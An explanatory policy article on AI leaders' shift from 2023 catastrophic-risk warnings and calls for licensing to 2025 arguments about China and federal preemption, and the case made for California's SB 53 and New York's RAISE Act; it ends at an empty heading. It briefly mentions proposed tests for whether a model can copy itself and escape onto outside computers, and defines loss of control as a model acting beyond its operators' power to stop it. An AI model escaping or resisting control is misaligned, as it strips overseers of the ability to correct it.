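# AI company leaders' turn from catastrophic-risk warnings in 2025, and the case made for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

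## What was the argument from AI leaders' own warnings, and what did it rest on?

In late 2025 the governors of California and New York signed laws aimed at disasters that the most powerful artificial intelligence models might cause. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, on 29 September. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December. Supporters of state bills like these had quoted the heads of the AI companies, who had said in public, and in one case under oath, that their technology could do enormous harm and that governments should regulate it. By 2025 several of the same companies were talking mostly about competition with China and asking Washington to override state AI laws. Whether that turn explains the case legislators made for the two laws depends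 partly on what role the quotations had originally played in the argument.

### Frontier developers, catastrophe and the states

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. SB 53 covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion) to train a model, which few companies can afford. The heaviest duties fall only on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a floor vote that September. In an earlier analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), staff wrote, "A frontier model could help cure disease or design the next pandemic."

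Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or very large damage from an AI model, for instance through weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control (a model acting in ways its operators cannot stop). Each bill sets its own threshold, which for SB 53 is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. At a hearing on 11 September 2025, a legislator asked the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, what the worst case was. He described models that could be used for nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and models that make it easier to shut down the banking system or the electric grid. He said these concerns had "come out from the labs". CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), records the exchange. Everything he listed falls well short of human extinction, the subject of the industry's best-known warning.

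A US state can regulate a company that does business there even if its headquarters are elsewhere, which gives California wide reach over AI. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom said the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and Wiener told the hearing that, as far as he knew, the rest did business there too. Wiener also said that a single federal rule would be ideal, but he was not counting on one because Congress had not passed even a simple data privacy law. California had already written its own rules on data privacy and on net neutrality (the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike) while Congress did nothing.

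Opponents of state AI laws object that companies would face different rules in every state, and some supporters partly agree. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told legislators that such rules would be better made at the federal level, but it backed SB 53 because AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington."

Federal preemption means that federal law displaces state law. A valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can go further and bar the states from regulating a subject altogether. SB 53 similarly stops California's cities and counties from writing their own rules for frontier models. In 2025, members of Congress tried to use a budget bill to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reported that they removed the provision before the Senate passed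 the bill.

### What the leaders said in 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most powerful model, in March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. Elon Musk signed it. The letter came mostly from the industry's critics, but it already used developers' own words to support its case. It quoted OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and replied: "We agree. That point is now." It also called for new regulatory authorities for AI, tracking of large pools of computing power, outside audits and liability for harm.

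Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he called regulation of AI "essential" and proposed that the government consider licensing or registration for models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". According to the rush transcript by Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*, Senator John Kennedy asked him for two or three concrete reforms. Altman named a new agency that could grant and withdraw licences, safety tests that a model would have to pass before release, and audits by independent experts. One test would check whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers.

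Altman wanted licensing only for much more powerful systems that might come later, and he did not want new law to hold back smaller companies, open-source projects or researchers. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, thought a new agency was unnecessary and preferred rules for particular uses of AI. *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems* (O'Brien, 2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules.

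The same hearing included an early case of a legislator reading a leader's warning back to him. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was chairing, quoted Altman as having called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He then asked for Altman's biggest nightmare, suggesting it might be about jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who was also testifying, remarked that Altman had never told them his worst fear. Altman then said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

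The one-sentence Statement on AI Risk followed two weeks later, on 30 May. It says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman among the signatories, with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The statement proposes no policy, which probably helped it attract so many signatories. It was still very useful to campaigners, because three rival chief executives had agreed on the same words.

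### SB 1047

Wiener's first attempt at a law was SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, defined as a mass-casualty event or at least $500 million in damage, and to be able to shut the model down in an emergency. Fortune (2024) reported that they would also have had to undergo yearly audits and file a certificate of compliance with a new state office. The version that reached Newsom would have created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee the field.

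Supporters of SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill, used the industry's own statements to argue for it. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) contrasted Altman's remark that advanced AI could mean "lights out for all of us" with the companies' resistance to the bill. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener said the bill "codifies commitments" the largest developers had already made voluntarily. Supporters also made other arguments. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, cited worried "eminent scientists" and told KQED that nobody needed to believe in a robot uprising to support it. Google and Meta opposed the bill, OpenAI told Wiener that serious AI risks were a national security matter for the federal government, and Anthropic asked for extensive changes. Shortly before the final votes, Amodei wrote to Newsom that some framework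 of this kind was critical, though Fortune (2024) noted that he did not insist on this one. The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models regardless of how people used them, and so could give the public a "false sense of security" (*Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, Los Angeles Times, 2024). He then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, and Wiener later worked parts of its June 2025 report into SB 53.

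### Four premises

Put baldly, the argument says that the people who build this technology have warned that it could cause a catastrophe, so legislators should pass this bill. People often call it the "in their own words" argument. It is a long way from the warning to the bill, and four premises have to cover the distance:

1. The speakers know the technology.
2. They speak against their own commercial interest.
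3. The warning still stands.
4. The warning supports the measure proposed.

The premise about knowledge explains why a legislator would quote Altman rather than a worried outsider. Developers see test results and unreleased models that other people do not. At the 2023 hearing, Marcus complained that nobody outside OpenAI could say what data had gone into GPT-4: "I guess Sam knows, but the rest of us do not." When a few companies hold the evidence, lawmakers have to rely on someone else's judgment, and the developers' judgment is the best informed.

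Expertise does not guarantee honesty, so the argument also relied on the premise that the executives were speaking against their own interest. A manufacturer who calls its own product dangerous is more believable than a competitor who says so, and courts apply similar reasoning when they admit a hearsay statement because it was against the speaker's interest. Kennedy's questions to Altman touched on this, perhaps by accident. Altman told him that he had no equity in OpenAI and was paid enough for health insurance, and Kennedy replied that Altman needed a lawyer or an agent. A listener could conclude that Altman had nothing to gain. But on the day the one-sentence statement appeared, a Los Angeles Times (2023) headline asked whether it was a marketing ploy. Someone who thinks it was can still regard the executives as experts, but would give their warning no more weight than any other expert's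 opinion, and possibly less.

If a chief executive warned of extinction in 2023 and has since changed his mind for reasons he can give, a legislator who quotes the warning in 2025 should explain that it shows what the executive used to think. It is much less clear what follows when a leader stops repeating a warning without retracting it. Whether leaders still held their earlier views became a live issue when Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025 with a different message.

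Finally, the warnings did not directly support the bill. A warning that AI could cause extinction does not settle whether a state should regulate it, or whether the law should require a licence, an audit or a published safety plan. In 2023 Altman asked the United States Senate for a licensing agency, whereas SB 1047 was a state bill and contained no licence. Anyone who quoted him in its favour therefore had to assume, roughly, that someone who wants strict federal control has no good reason to oppose a milder state version. They also had to infer a risk of $500 million in damage from a warning about human extinction. That inference is easier, since a system capable of the greater harm could presumably cause the lesser one.

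Lovely's essay on SB 1047, published in *The Nation* in August 2024 while the bill was still before the Assembly, shows all of this. Near the start, Lovely writes that, according to the companies themselves, human-level AI could arrive within five years, with extinction "on the table". Readers of a political magazine cannot check either claim, so the argument there rests almost entirely on the knowledge premise. Lovely then gives Altman's "lights out" line without a date, as something that leaders have "repeatedly stated", and so treats the warning as still in force without arguing that it is. On interest, Lovely quotes Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, who had said that the incentives of corporations are "horrendously warped, including ours", a remark that persuades because it is unflattering to Clark himself.

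Lovely relies mostly on people other than the executives to argue for SB 1047 itself. The essay reports that Wiener and two of the bill's co-sponsors were far more concerned with catastrophes than with extinction, and it cites a letter in which three leading AI experts and a scholar of internet law called safety testing necessary. The executives could not have supplied this part of the argument, because none of the major developers supported the bill.

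Lovely also makes a simpler charge, that AI's industrialists want regulation "until someone tries to regulate them." This charge requires only that the companies asked for rules and then resisted them, so it can persuade even a reader who thinks the warnings were exaggerated or self-serving. But it is a complaint about the companies, and a legislator could fully accept it and still think SB 1047 was a bad bill.

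## How did AI leaders' public language change between 2023 and 2025?

On 8 May 2025, almost two years after asking senators for a licensing agency, Altman told a Senate hearing that requiring AI companies to get the government's approval in advance would be "disastrous". Lima-Strong (2025), who published the transcript as *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*, described the hearing as a notable shift in posture for some of the industry's leaders.

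A leader can easily stop asking for binding rules while still warning that AI might cause a catastrophe, or the reverse. In 2023 Altman gave the warning and made the request in the same testimony. By the summer of 2025 he had withdrawn most of the request but still sometimes gave the warning.

### Two hearings on different subjects

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held the 2023 hearing, titled "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence". Blumenthal, a Democrat, opened it by suggesting that the law should require companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and let independent researchers examine them. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before senators to "plead with us to regulate them".

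The Commerce Committee, chaired by the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, called its 2025 hearing "Winning the AI Race". Cruz said that America had to beat China, and that Congress should treat AI as lightly as it had treated the early internet. One precedent he cited was a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes, which Congress passed in 1998 to keep state laws from breaking up online commerce. Altman sat beside Lisa Su, head of the chip designer AMD; Michael Intrator, head of the data-centre company CoreWeave; and Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president.

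In his 2023 opening statement Altman said that AI created serious risks and, as O'Brien reported that day, that government intervention "will be critical". He gave no warnings in his spoken opening in 2025. He put his script aside, saying that his written testimony covered the basics, and told a story about learning to program in his attic in St. Louis. He said that more than 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that the country needed far more data centres, chips and electricity.

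Some of this difference comes from the senators' questions, which in 2025 were mostly about power supplies, building permits, chip exports and Chinese competition. The comparison is more reliable where senators asked him roughly the same question in both years, as they did about government approval.

### From a licence to "disastrous"

At a 2023 Senate hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, saying that a commission has to license a reactor before anyone can build it. When he asked whether the same should apply to the tools OpenAI CEO Sam Altman was building, Altman replied, "We've been calling for this." Altman also agreed that the agency licensing AI should be able to take a licence away. Later in the hearing, Senator Peter Welch made the same comparison, and Altman called it a great analogy.

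Senator Jon Ossoff asked which models the law should cover. According to Hendrix, Altman said the easiest test was the amount of computation that went into a model, with a threshold the government could change as algorithms improved. (SB 53 later used a computation threshold.) Altman preferred a test based on what a model could do, though he thought it would be harder to write. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he mentioned models that could manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs and models that could help create new biological agents.

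Together with the safety tests that he wanted models to pass before release, this would have required a company with a sufficiently powerful model to get a federal agency's approval before releasing it.

Cruz raised the subject in very different terms in 2025. He said SB 1047 would have created a "California DMV for AI model registration", a reference to the state's motor vehicle office, and asked how much America would hurt its chances in the race if it followed Europe into "heavy-handed prior approval". Altman said this would be disastrous. He said AI systems depend on computing power, algorithms and data, and that if American rules restricted any of these, or stopped companies from building what customers wanted, people would use a better product from elsewhere. He was also nervous about standards that came too early.

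Cruz's question was loaded. SB 1047 did not require a licence, and Senator Brian Schatz, who spoke next, said that nobody on the Democratic side was proposing European-style approval. Altman may therefore have been rejecting only a slow, sweeping bureaucracy. But he did not say that he still wanted approval for the few most dangerous models, the only ones his 2023 proposal covered, and the drawbacks he listed all concerned competitiveness. He did not discuss whether an approval process might catch a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

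A better defence of his consistency is that he may have believed in 2025 that licensing was not yet needed. In 2023 he had told Senator Mazie Hirono that it was for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, and that getting there might take a long time. But he did not give this reason in 2025, and other things he said that day make the position difficult to hold. He told Senator John Fetterman that AI tools were starting to help create their own successors, and that this felt like a new era of human history. If he thought artificial general intelligence was getting closer, his 2023 argument for a licence had become stronger.

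### What he still supported

When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough for now, Altman said, "No, I think some policy is good," but added that learning more about how the world works had made him more afraid that regulation could go too far. He told Senator Amy Klobuchar that a risk-based approach made sense to him, and he agreed with her that people harmed by AI-made fakes need some means of enforcement or damages. He wanted rules that would "not slow us down".

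Altman's view of who should write the standards had changed more. In 2023 he wanted the government to create safety standards and an agency to enforce them. In 2025 Senator Maria Cantwell asked the witnesses for a yes or no on whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, needed to set AI standards. Su, Intrator and Smith said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He later said industry should work out the standards and a government body could then adopt them. Cantwell was mostly asking about common technical standards like those that helped the internet grow, so his answer is weaker evidence of his views on safety tests than it may seem.

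Altman also continued to praise outside testing. In 2023 he had wanted the law to require independent audits. When Senator John Hickenlooper asked in 2025 about independent evaluations "done voluntarily", Altman said external testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process and had found problems its own staff had missed, but nobody asked him whether the law should still require audits.

How Altman wanted the largest companies regulated is a smaller point, but it bears on the suspicion that he had wanted regulation to keep out competitors. GeekWire reported after the 2023 hearing that he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to build the most powerful models, including his own. In 2025 he favoured "one federal approach focused on light touch and even playing field", echoing a phrase from Cruz's question.

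Altman's language on privacy changed in a similar way. In 2023 he told Ossoff that a national privacy law would be good, and that people should be able to keep their data out of training. At the 2025 hearing Senator Ed Markey said that Altman had recently argued against privacy regulation for AI and in favour of responding quickly as problems emerged. Markey's time ran out before Altman could answer. But Altman had earlier told another senator that privacy would become one of the most important issues in AI, and had urged Congress to take it seriously. He evidently thought the problem was growing, but seemed less keen on making rules for it in advance.

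### Warnings of catastrophe

After naming his worst fear in 2023, Altman added, "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." Marcus, who was sitting beside him and was no admirer of OpenAI, told the senators that Altman's sincerity about these fears was apparent in person in a way that television did not convey.

Even then, Altman opposed the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute's letter had demanded. When Senator Josh Hawley asked about it, Altman said it was the wrong approach and that audits and safety standards mattered more than a fixed period of delay. He did expect that developers would someday find something they did not understand and have to stop.

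The 2025 hearing had no equivalent exchange. Senator Tim Sheehy joked that the witnesses made him sleep better about Terminator and Skynet. Fetterman asked about the singularity, the idea that AI will begin to improve itself and change the world faster than anyone can foresee. Altman said he was incredibly excited but cautious, and that people had to approach the technology with humility. He described other harms in more detail: children's relationships with chatbots, adults' reliance on them for emotional support, cloned voices in scam calls, and jobs changing faster than society could adapt. He also worried about hidden back doors in foreign AI systems that Americans did not trust.

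Smith was the witness who mentioned weapons of mass destruction, while discussing exports of advanced chips. He said the export conditions should rule out certain uses of AI, such as creating "the next pandemic, a biological weapon, a nuclear weapon". He evidently thought the possibility serious enough to address in trade rules, but the hearing was about winning the AI race, and nobody followed up on his point.

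Altman still believed in the danger. In July 2025, two months later, he said at a Federal Reserve conference that he had been trying to "flash the warning lights" about biological threats, which he had named to Ossoff in 2023 as a reason to license a model. But he no longer proposed licensing. In the second half of 2025, a legislator could therefore fairly cite his warnings as his current view, but not his 2023 call for licensing.

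### China, and the fifty states

Altman was already raising competition with China in 2023. When Welch asked him at a hearing that year what might go wrong with a new agency, he first mentioned that it might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". At the same hearing, Blumenthal warned that adversaries would not wait, and Senator Cory Booker said of a pause, "Nobody's pausing. This thing is a race."

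In 2023, though, Altman still wanted the agency, and he treated Chinese competition as a reason to design it well. He also wanted international controls. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, and said the United States could get other countries to accept common standards because it had so much power over the supply of AI chips. In 2025 he described America's strength in chips as a way to win customers. He wanted the whole world to use American technology, from chips to ChatGPT. He accepted that some export restrictions would have to stay, but said America should think more about leading the spread of AI than about stopping it.

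Cruz asked all the witnesses who was ahead in AI. Altman said he thought American models were the best in the world, but that their lead was "not a huge amount of time". A narrow lead makes any delay look risky, and his other answers on regulation mostly followed from that.

The objection to a patchwork of state rules also dates back to the 2023 hearing, where Marcus, one of the strongest advocates of regulation, raised it. If Missouri and California had different rules, he said, companies might have to train separate models for each, at great expense and with a large climate impact. He was arguing for global coordination. When Senator Cynthia Lummis asked Altman about such a patchwork in 2025, he said it would be "quite bad", he could hardly imagine complying with 50 sets of rules, and some of the dozens of state bills would slow companies down. Lummis then asked whether any witness disagreed,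 and none did.

Cruz ended by asking whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state regulation of AI, or some other form of federal preemption. Altman said he was not sure what a ten-year learning period meant, but that a single light-touch federal approach sounded great to him. This fell well short of endorsing the state-law moratorium. Congress can replace state rules with a federal rule or block them without a replacement, and Altman had supported only a single federal approach.

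He had always preferred federal rules, so his objection to state bills did not in itself contradict his 2023 testimony. But the federal system he had in mind in 2023 would have been much stricter than anything in SB 1047, while a light-touch one might easily be weaker. He also wanted federal rules to replace state ones, which mattered more to supporters of state bills as his federal proposal became less strict.

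### Microsoft's position

Smith agreed with Altman when Cruz asked about prior approval. He said the country should be careful not to have "pre-approval requirements, including at state levels", because they would slow innovation. Yet when Cruz turned to the ten-year learning period, Smith said the federal government should be able to lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews".

The two answers are compatible if a review is less than an approval, for instance if officials may examine a model but not forbid its release, though Smith did not spell this out. He told Hickenlooper about a private version of such a review, in which a joint Microsoft and OpenAI deployment safety board decided whether OpenAI's models were safe to release, and Microsoft then ran its own checks on the products it built with them. He did not ask Congress to require such boards.

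He was also warier than Altman of leaving things to industry. He told Senator Todd Young that America could not influence other countries' rules if it did nothing itself. His example was privacy, where Congress never passed a national law, Europe passed two, and most sizable American companies ended up following the European rules at home. Like Altman, he recommended a lightweight federal framework, but he was clearer that the government should adopt one.

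### The other developers

Nobody from Google, Meta, Anthropic or xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, testified at either hearing, so comparing the two can show a change in Altman but very little about his rivals. Those rivals did not all start from the same position in 2023. Hassabis, Amodei and Musk had each signed a public warning. Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement, so the company did not go back on it by opposing SB 1047.

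Anthropic moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI on state law, seeking extensive changes to SB 1047 in 2024 but backing SB 53 in 2025. Its position changed less than this suggests, because SB 53 required less of developers than SB 1047 would have. But the industry had not uniformly turned against legislators in 2025, and Anthropic, whose chief executive had signed the extinction statement, was still willing to support a state law.

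### Why Altman's position changed

One explanation is the change of government. Lima-Strong noted that this was the biggest congressional hearing on AI since Donald Trump's return to the White House, and that the president had prioritized removing what he saw as barriers to AI, including Joe Biden's executive order. In his opening remarks, Cruz complained that Biden's order had cast AI as "dangerous and opaque", and that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such regulation. Altman, who had been the most prominent of them, spoke a few minutes later and said he had been very inspired by what Cruz said.

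His answers also varied with the questioner. He used the word "disastrous" in answer to Cruz, and told Democrats he supported some policy, a risk-based approach and outside testing. He may have been telling senators what they wanted to hear, but a witness with moderate views could also answer this way if one side's question was hostile and the other's friendly, so the pattern proves little by itself. If he was accommodating senators in 2025, he may have done the same in 2023, when they wanted regulation. Anyone who dismisses his 2025 testimony as politics therefore has reason to doubt his earlier testimony too.

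A second possible cause is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model, released in January 2025, came close to the best American systems. Altman gave this explanation almost no support, though he had an obvious motive to play down a competitor. When Cruz asked how important DeepSeek was, he said, "Not a huge deal." He said it had made a good open-source model and an app that briefly overtook ChatGPT in downloads, but he did not expect the app to displace American ones. Smith was not shocked by DeepSeek and said that Microsoft had already been following the company. Intrator thought that DeepSeek had mattered chiefly by alerting the wider public to Chinese AI. If he was right, R1 probably affected Altman's testimony through the senators, two of whom suggested that China was about six months behind or less.

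The commercial explanation has more evidence behind it. When Altman asked for licences in 2023, they were for systems that did not yet exist, and ChatGPT, as he later put it, was "a curiosity". By May 2025 it had 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI had announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build AI infrastructure in the United States. Altman said that Europe's long process had held back OpenAI's products, and that staff had an in-joke about announcing great new ones that were "not available in the EU". He also worried about rules on training data. When he argued that American companies had to win at the level of products, he admitted that he was "talking my book a little bit".

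But commercial interest could explain the 2023 testimony equally well. Marcus had warned that heavy rules might keep out small companies while large ones coped, and OpenAI would have been one of the large ones. Because commercial interest fits both positions, it cannot show which was sincere. OpenAI's growth does help explain the timing, since prior approval would have cost the company far more in 2025 than in 2023.

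Altman explained his shift to Schatz by saying that experience had made him more afraid of regulation going too far. His only concrete example was the delays in Europe. He already knew about this risk in 2023, when he told Welch that an agency might slow the industry or burden start-ups, but he thought an agency was worth having anyway. His explanation, then, is that he came to give the risk more weight. That is believable, but it does not explain why his fear of bad regulation grew so much faster than his fear of dangerous models.

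Neither Trump's election nor DeepSeek's R1 can explain why OpenAI began resisting state AI law, because the company opposed SB 1047 in the summer of 2024, months before either event. Both could have contributed to Altman's rejection of prior approval by any government, as could the growth of ChatGPT, since all three came between his two appearances.

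## What did the developers ask Washington and the states to do?

OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in March 2025, two months before Altman told Cruz that he was not sure what a ten-year learning period meant. It made the request while the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy was drafting an AI Action Plan and inviting public comment. Thousands of companies and groups replied. Unlike witnesses at a hearing, the developers could choose their own subjects, so their replies are good evidence of what they wanted that spring. But the administration had said that it wanted to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hindering the private sector, so a company hoping for favours had little reason to dwell on danger.

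### OpenAI's proposed exchange

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, put preemption first among the company's detailed proposals. He offered the government a bargain in which companies would volunteer to work with a single federal office, which he called a "front door". The Commerce Department would run it, perhaps by remaking the US AI Safety Institute, the department's existing body for testing models. Companies would give officials access and share what they were learning about risks and capabilities. The government could test models at federal agencies' secure sites, compare American systems with foreign ones, and coordinate technical standards for guarding against national security risks.

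In return, a participating company would get easier routes to government contracts, protection for the information it shared, and classified intelligence about threats. It would also get liability protections, "including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". Lehane's example of such a regulation was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed less than six months earlier. Lehane acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could grant preemption.

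Under Lehane's plan, a developer could have escaped binding state duties without taking on any federal ones. The version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe and to undergo audits. Cooperation under Lehane's plan was "purely voluntary and optional", and a company would not have had to delay or change a model if federal testers found something alarming. The government would have gained real information, but it could not have compelled anyone to provide it. A supporter of the plan could reasonably say that access to unreleased models is worth more than a published safety plan, but that is a reason to require access.

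Lehane justified the relief by pointing to China. He listed "regulatory arbitrage" among China's strategic advantages, meaning that American states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He argued that compliance would therefore slow only the American companies, and that the rules might also reduce the quality of the training data available to them. He said DeepSeek showed that the American lead was "not wide" and was narrowing. OpenAI (2025) publicly announced the plan as a way to neutralise any benefit China might gain from burdensome state laws.

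This was a forecast. No state had a law on catastrophic risk from frontier models in force when DeepSeek released R1, so a law like SB 1047 could not have narrowed the American lead. Lehane also cited 781 AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year. Those bills covered every kind of AI policy, but he specified relief from rules on frontier model security, a far smaller group. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 before R1 existed, so DeepSeek only gave the company a more urgent reason for a position it already held.

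### Google, Meta and Anthropic

Google asked for much the same relief, but did not propose making it depend on whether a company let officials test its models. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google urged the administration to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state laws on frontier AI development", which it called "properly a federal prerogative". It wanted a unified national framework for frontier models, focused on national security. It also complained that policymakers had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, had signed the extinction statement less than two years before.

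Meta's chief worry was that Washington might restrict open models, which anyone can download and modify. Its submission, quoted in Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, called such models "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China". Meta also warned that fragmented state rules would raise compliance costs and stifle innovation, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. Uber and JPMorgan Chase, neither of which develops frontier models, also asked for federal preemption.

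Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, counted how often the companies used the word "safety". It appeared once in the submissions from OpenAI and Google and never in Meta's. The count is a crude measure, because companies had started to discuss the same dangers as national security issues. Lehane's proposal mentions cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks that frontier models could worsen. Anthropic's submission would also score low, since it used the word only in connection with the AI Safety Institute.

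Anthropic (2025) warned the White House that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development. It expected AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners as early as late 2026 or 2027. It said the government should require developers to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI systems posed them, but that officials first needed the capacity to gather that evidence.

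Anthropic cited competition with China as readily as its rivals did, but to support different policies. It reported that R1 had answered most of its staff's questions about biological weapons, even when the malicious intent was obvious, and concluded that the government should be able to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic. It also wanted tighter controls on chip exports. Its main requests concerned federal testing, exports, laboratory security, energy and government use of AI, none of which required Congress to override state law. A company could therefore cite competition with China without asking for preemption, and could even use it to argue for more federal scrutiny of itself.

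### The moratorium

That spring, Congress took up a much blunter form of preemption than OpenAI had proposed. The House put a provision into President Trump's tax and spending bill that would have stopped states and localities from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. It exempted some laws, including general laws that treat AI like anything else. But it reached well beyond frontier models, to laws on deepfakes and the use of AI in hiring, and it didn't replace the suspended laws with federal rules.

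Cruz's Senate version of the provision would have put states that enforced AI regulations at risk of losing federal funding for AI infrastructure and broadband, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The provision's supporters included David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology advisers. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) called it the top priority for big technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. This makes Smith's remark to Cruz in May, that Washington should lead on product safety, look more like an initial negotiating position.

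Amodei argued against the ten-year moratorium in a New York Times opinion piece in June, saying it was far too long for a technology that might change the world within two years. Without a federal plan, he said, the country would have neither state action nor a national policy. He wanted Congress to require frontier developers to publish how they test their models and what they do about the risks, and he accepted that such a standard could then replace state laws. In October he defended Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium and repeated the company's support for a unified federal approach, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). He also said that many other AI companies had opposed the moratorium, so Microsoft and Meta did not speak for the whole industry.

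Opponents outside the industry included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the provision would undermine state laws on privacy and children's online safety. She and Cruz agreed on a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some kinds of law. She then abandoned the deal and, with Cantwell, offered an amendment to remove the provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on 1 July 2025.

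Supporters of frontier legislation could welcome the vote, but it was weak evidence of what senators thought about catastrophic risk. Cantwell talked about robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans liked their own states' AI laws and did not want to put popular internet grants at risk. A senator could have held all these views and still opposed a law like SB 1047. The immediate effect of the vote was that California and New York could go ahead with their bills without Congress having already barred their enforcement.

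### Asking the states, and opposing a legislator

In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the California legislature, OpenAI wrote to Newsom, asking him to harmonise the state's rules with federal and international ones. The company proposed that California treat a frontier developer as complying with state requirements if the developer had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or had a safety agreement with a federal agency.

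This was much the same exchange Lehane had proposed in March, except that California could grant it without waiting for Congress. The request was more moderate than the moratorium, since the European code commits its signatories to assessing and managing severe risks. It was also odd, because OpenAI had complained in March about state bills modelled on European regulation. OpenAI probably made the request because it had already said it would sign the code, and complying with a second set of duties would cost more. The federal alternative was weaker than the code, since an agreement with an agency could be entirely voluntary. Anthropic, by contrast, endorsed SB 53 the following month.

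Other industry money went into elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns if it does not coordinate with the candidates. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* lists among the super PAC's funders the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife, Anna. The article does not list OpenAI as a funder, and Brockman's donations are not a statement of company policy. Still, it is hard to see a company president's political spending as unrelated to what the company wants.

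The committee targeted Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress in New York's 12th district. It spent more than $8 million against him, more than it had spent on any earlier race, and he was the only candidate it had opposed. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at the data company Palantir and for taking donations from its employees. The advertisements did not argue against the RAISE Act, but legislators in other states could easily have seen why the committee had picked him. Transformer compared the strategy to that of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024.

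Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, a fellow assemblyman, by about 35 percent to 39. It is hard to credit Leading the Future with the result, because super PACs that favour AI safety spent well over twice as much supporting Bores as it spent opposing him. Lasher was endorsed by the district's retiring congressman and by Hochul, for whom he had been director of policy, and had at least $10 million in backing from Michael Bloomberg. He disowned the AI money on both sides in his victory speech. The campaign also came too late to affect New York's law, which Hochul had signed six months before the vote. In a statement after the vote, Leading the Future again called for a national framework, promising to support policymakers who would pass one and make sure that America "wins the race against China".

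### The December 2025 order

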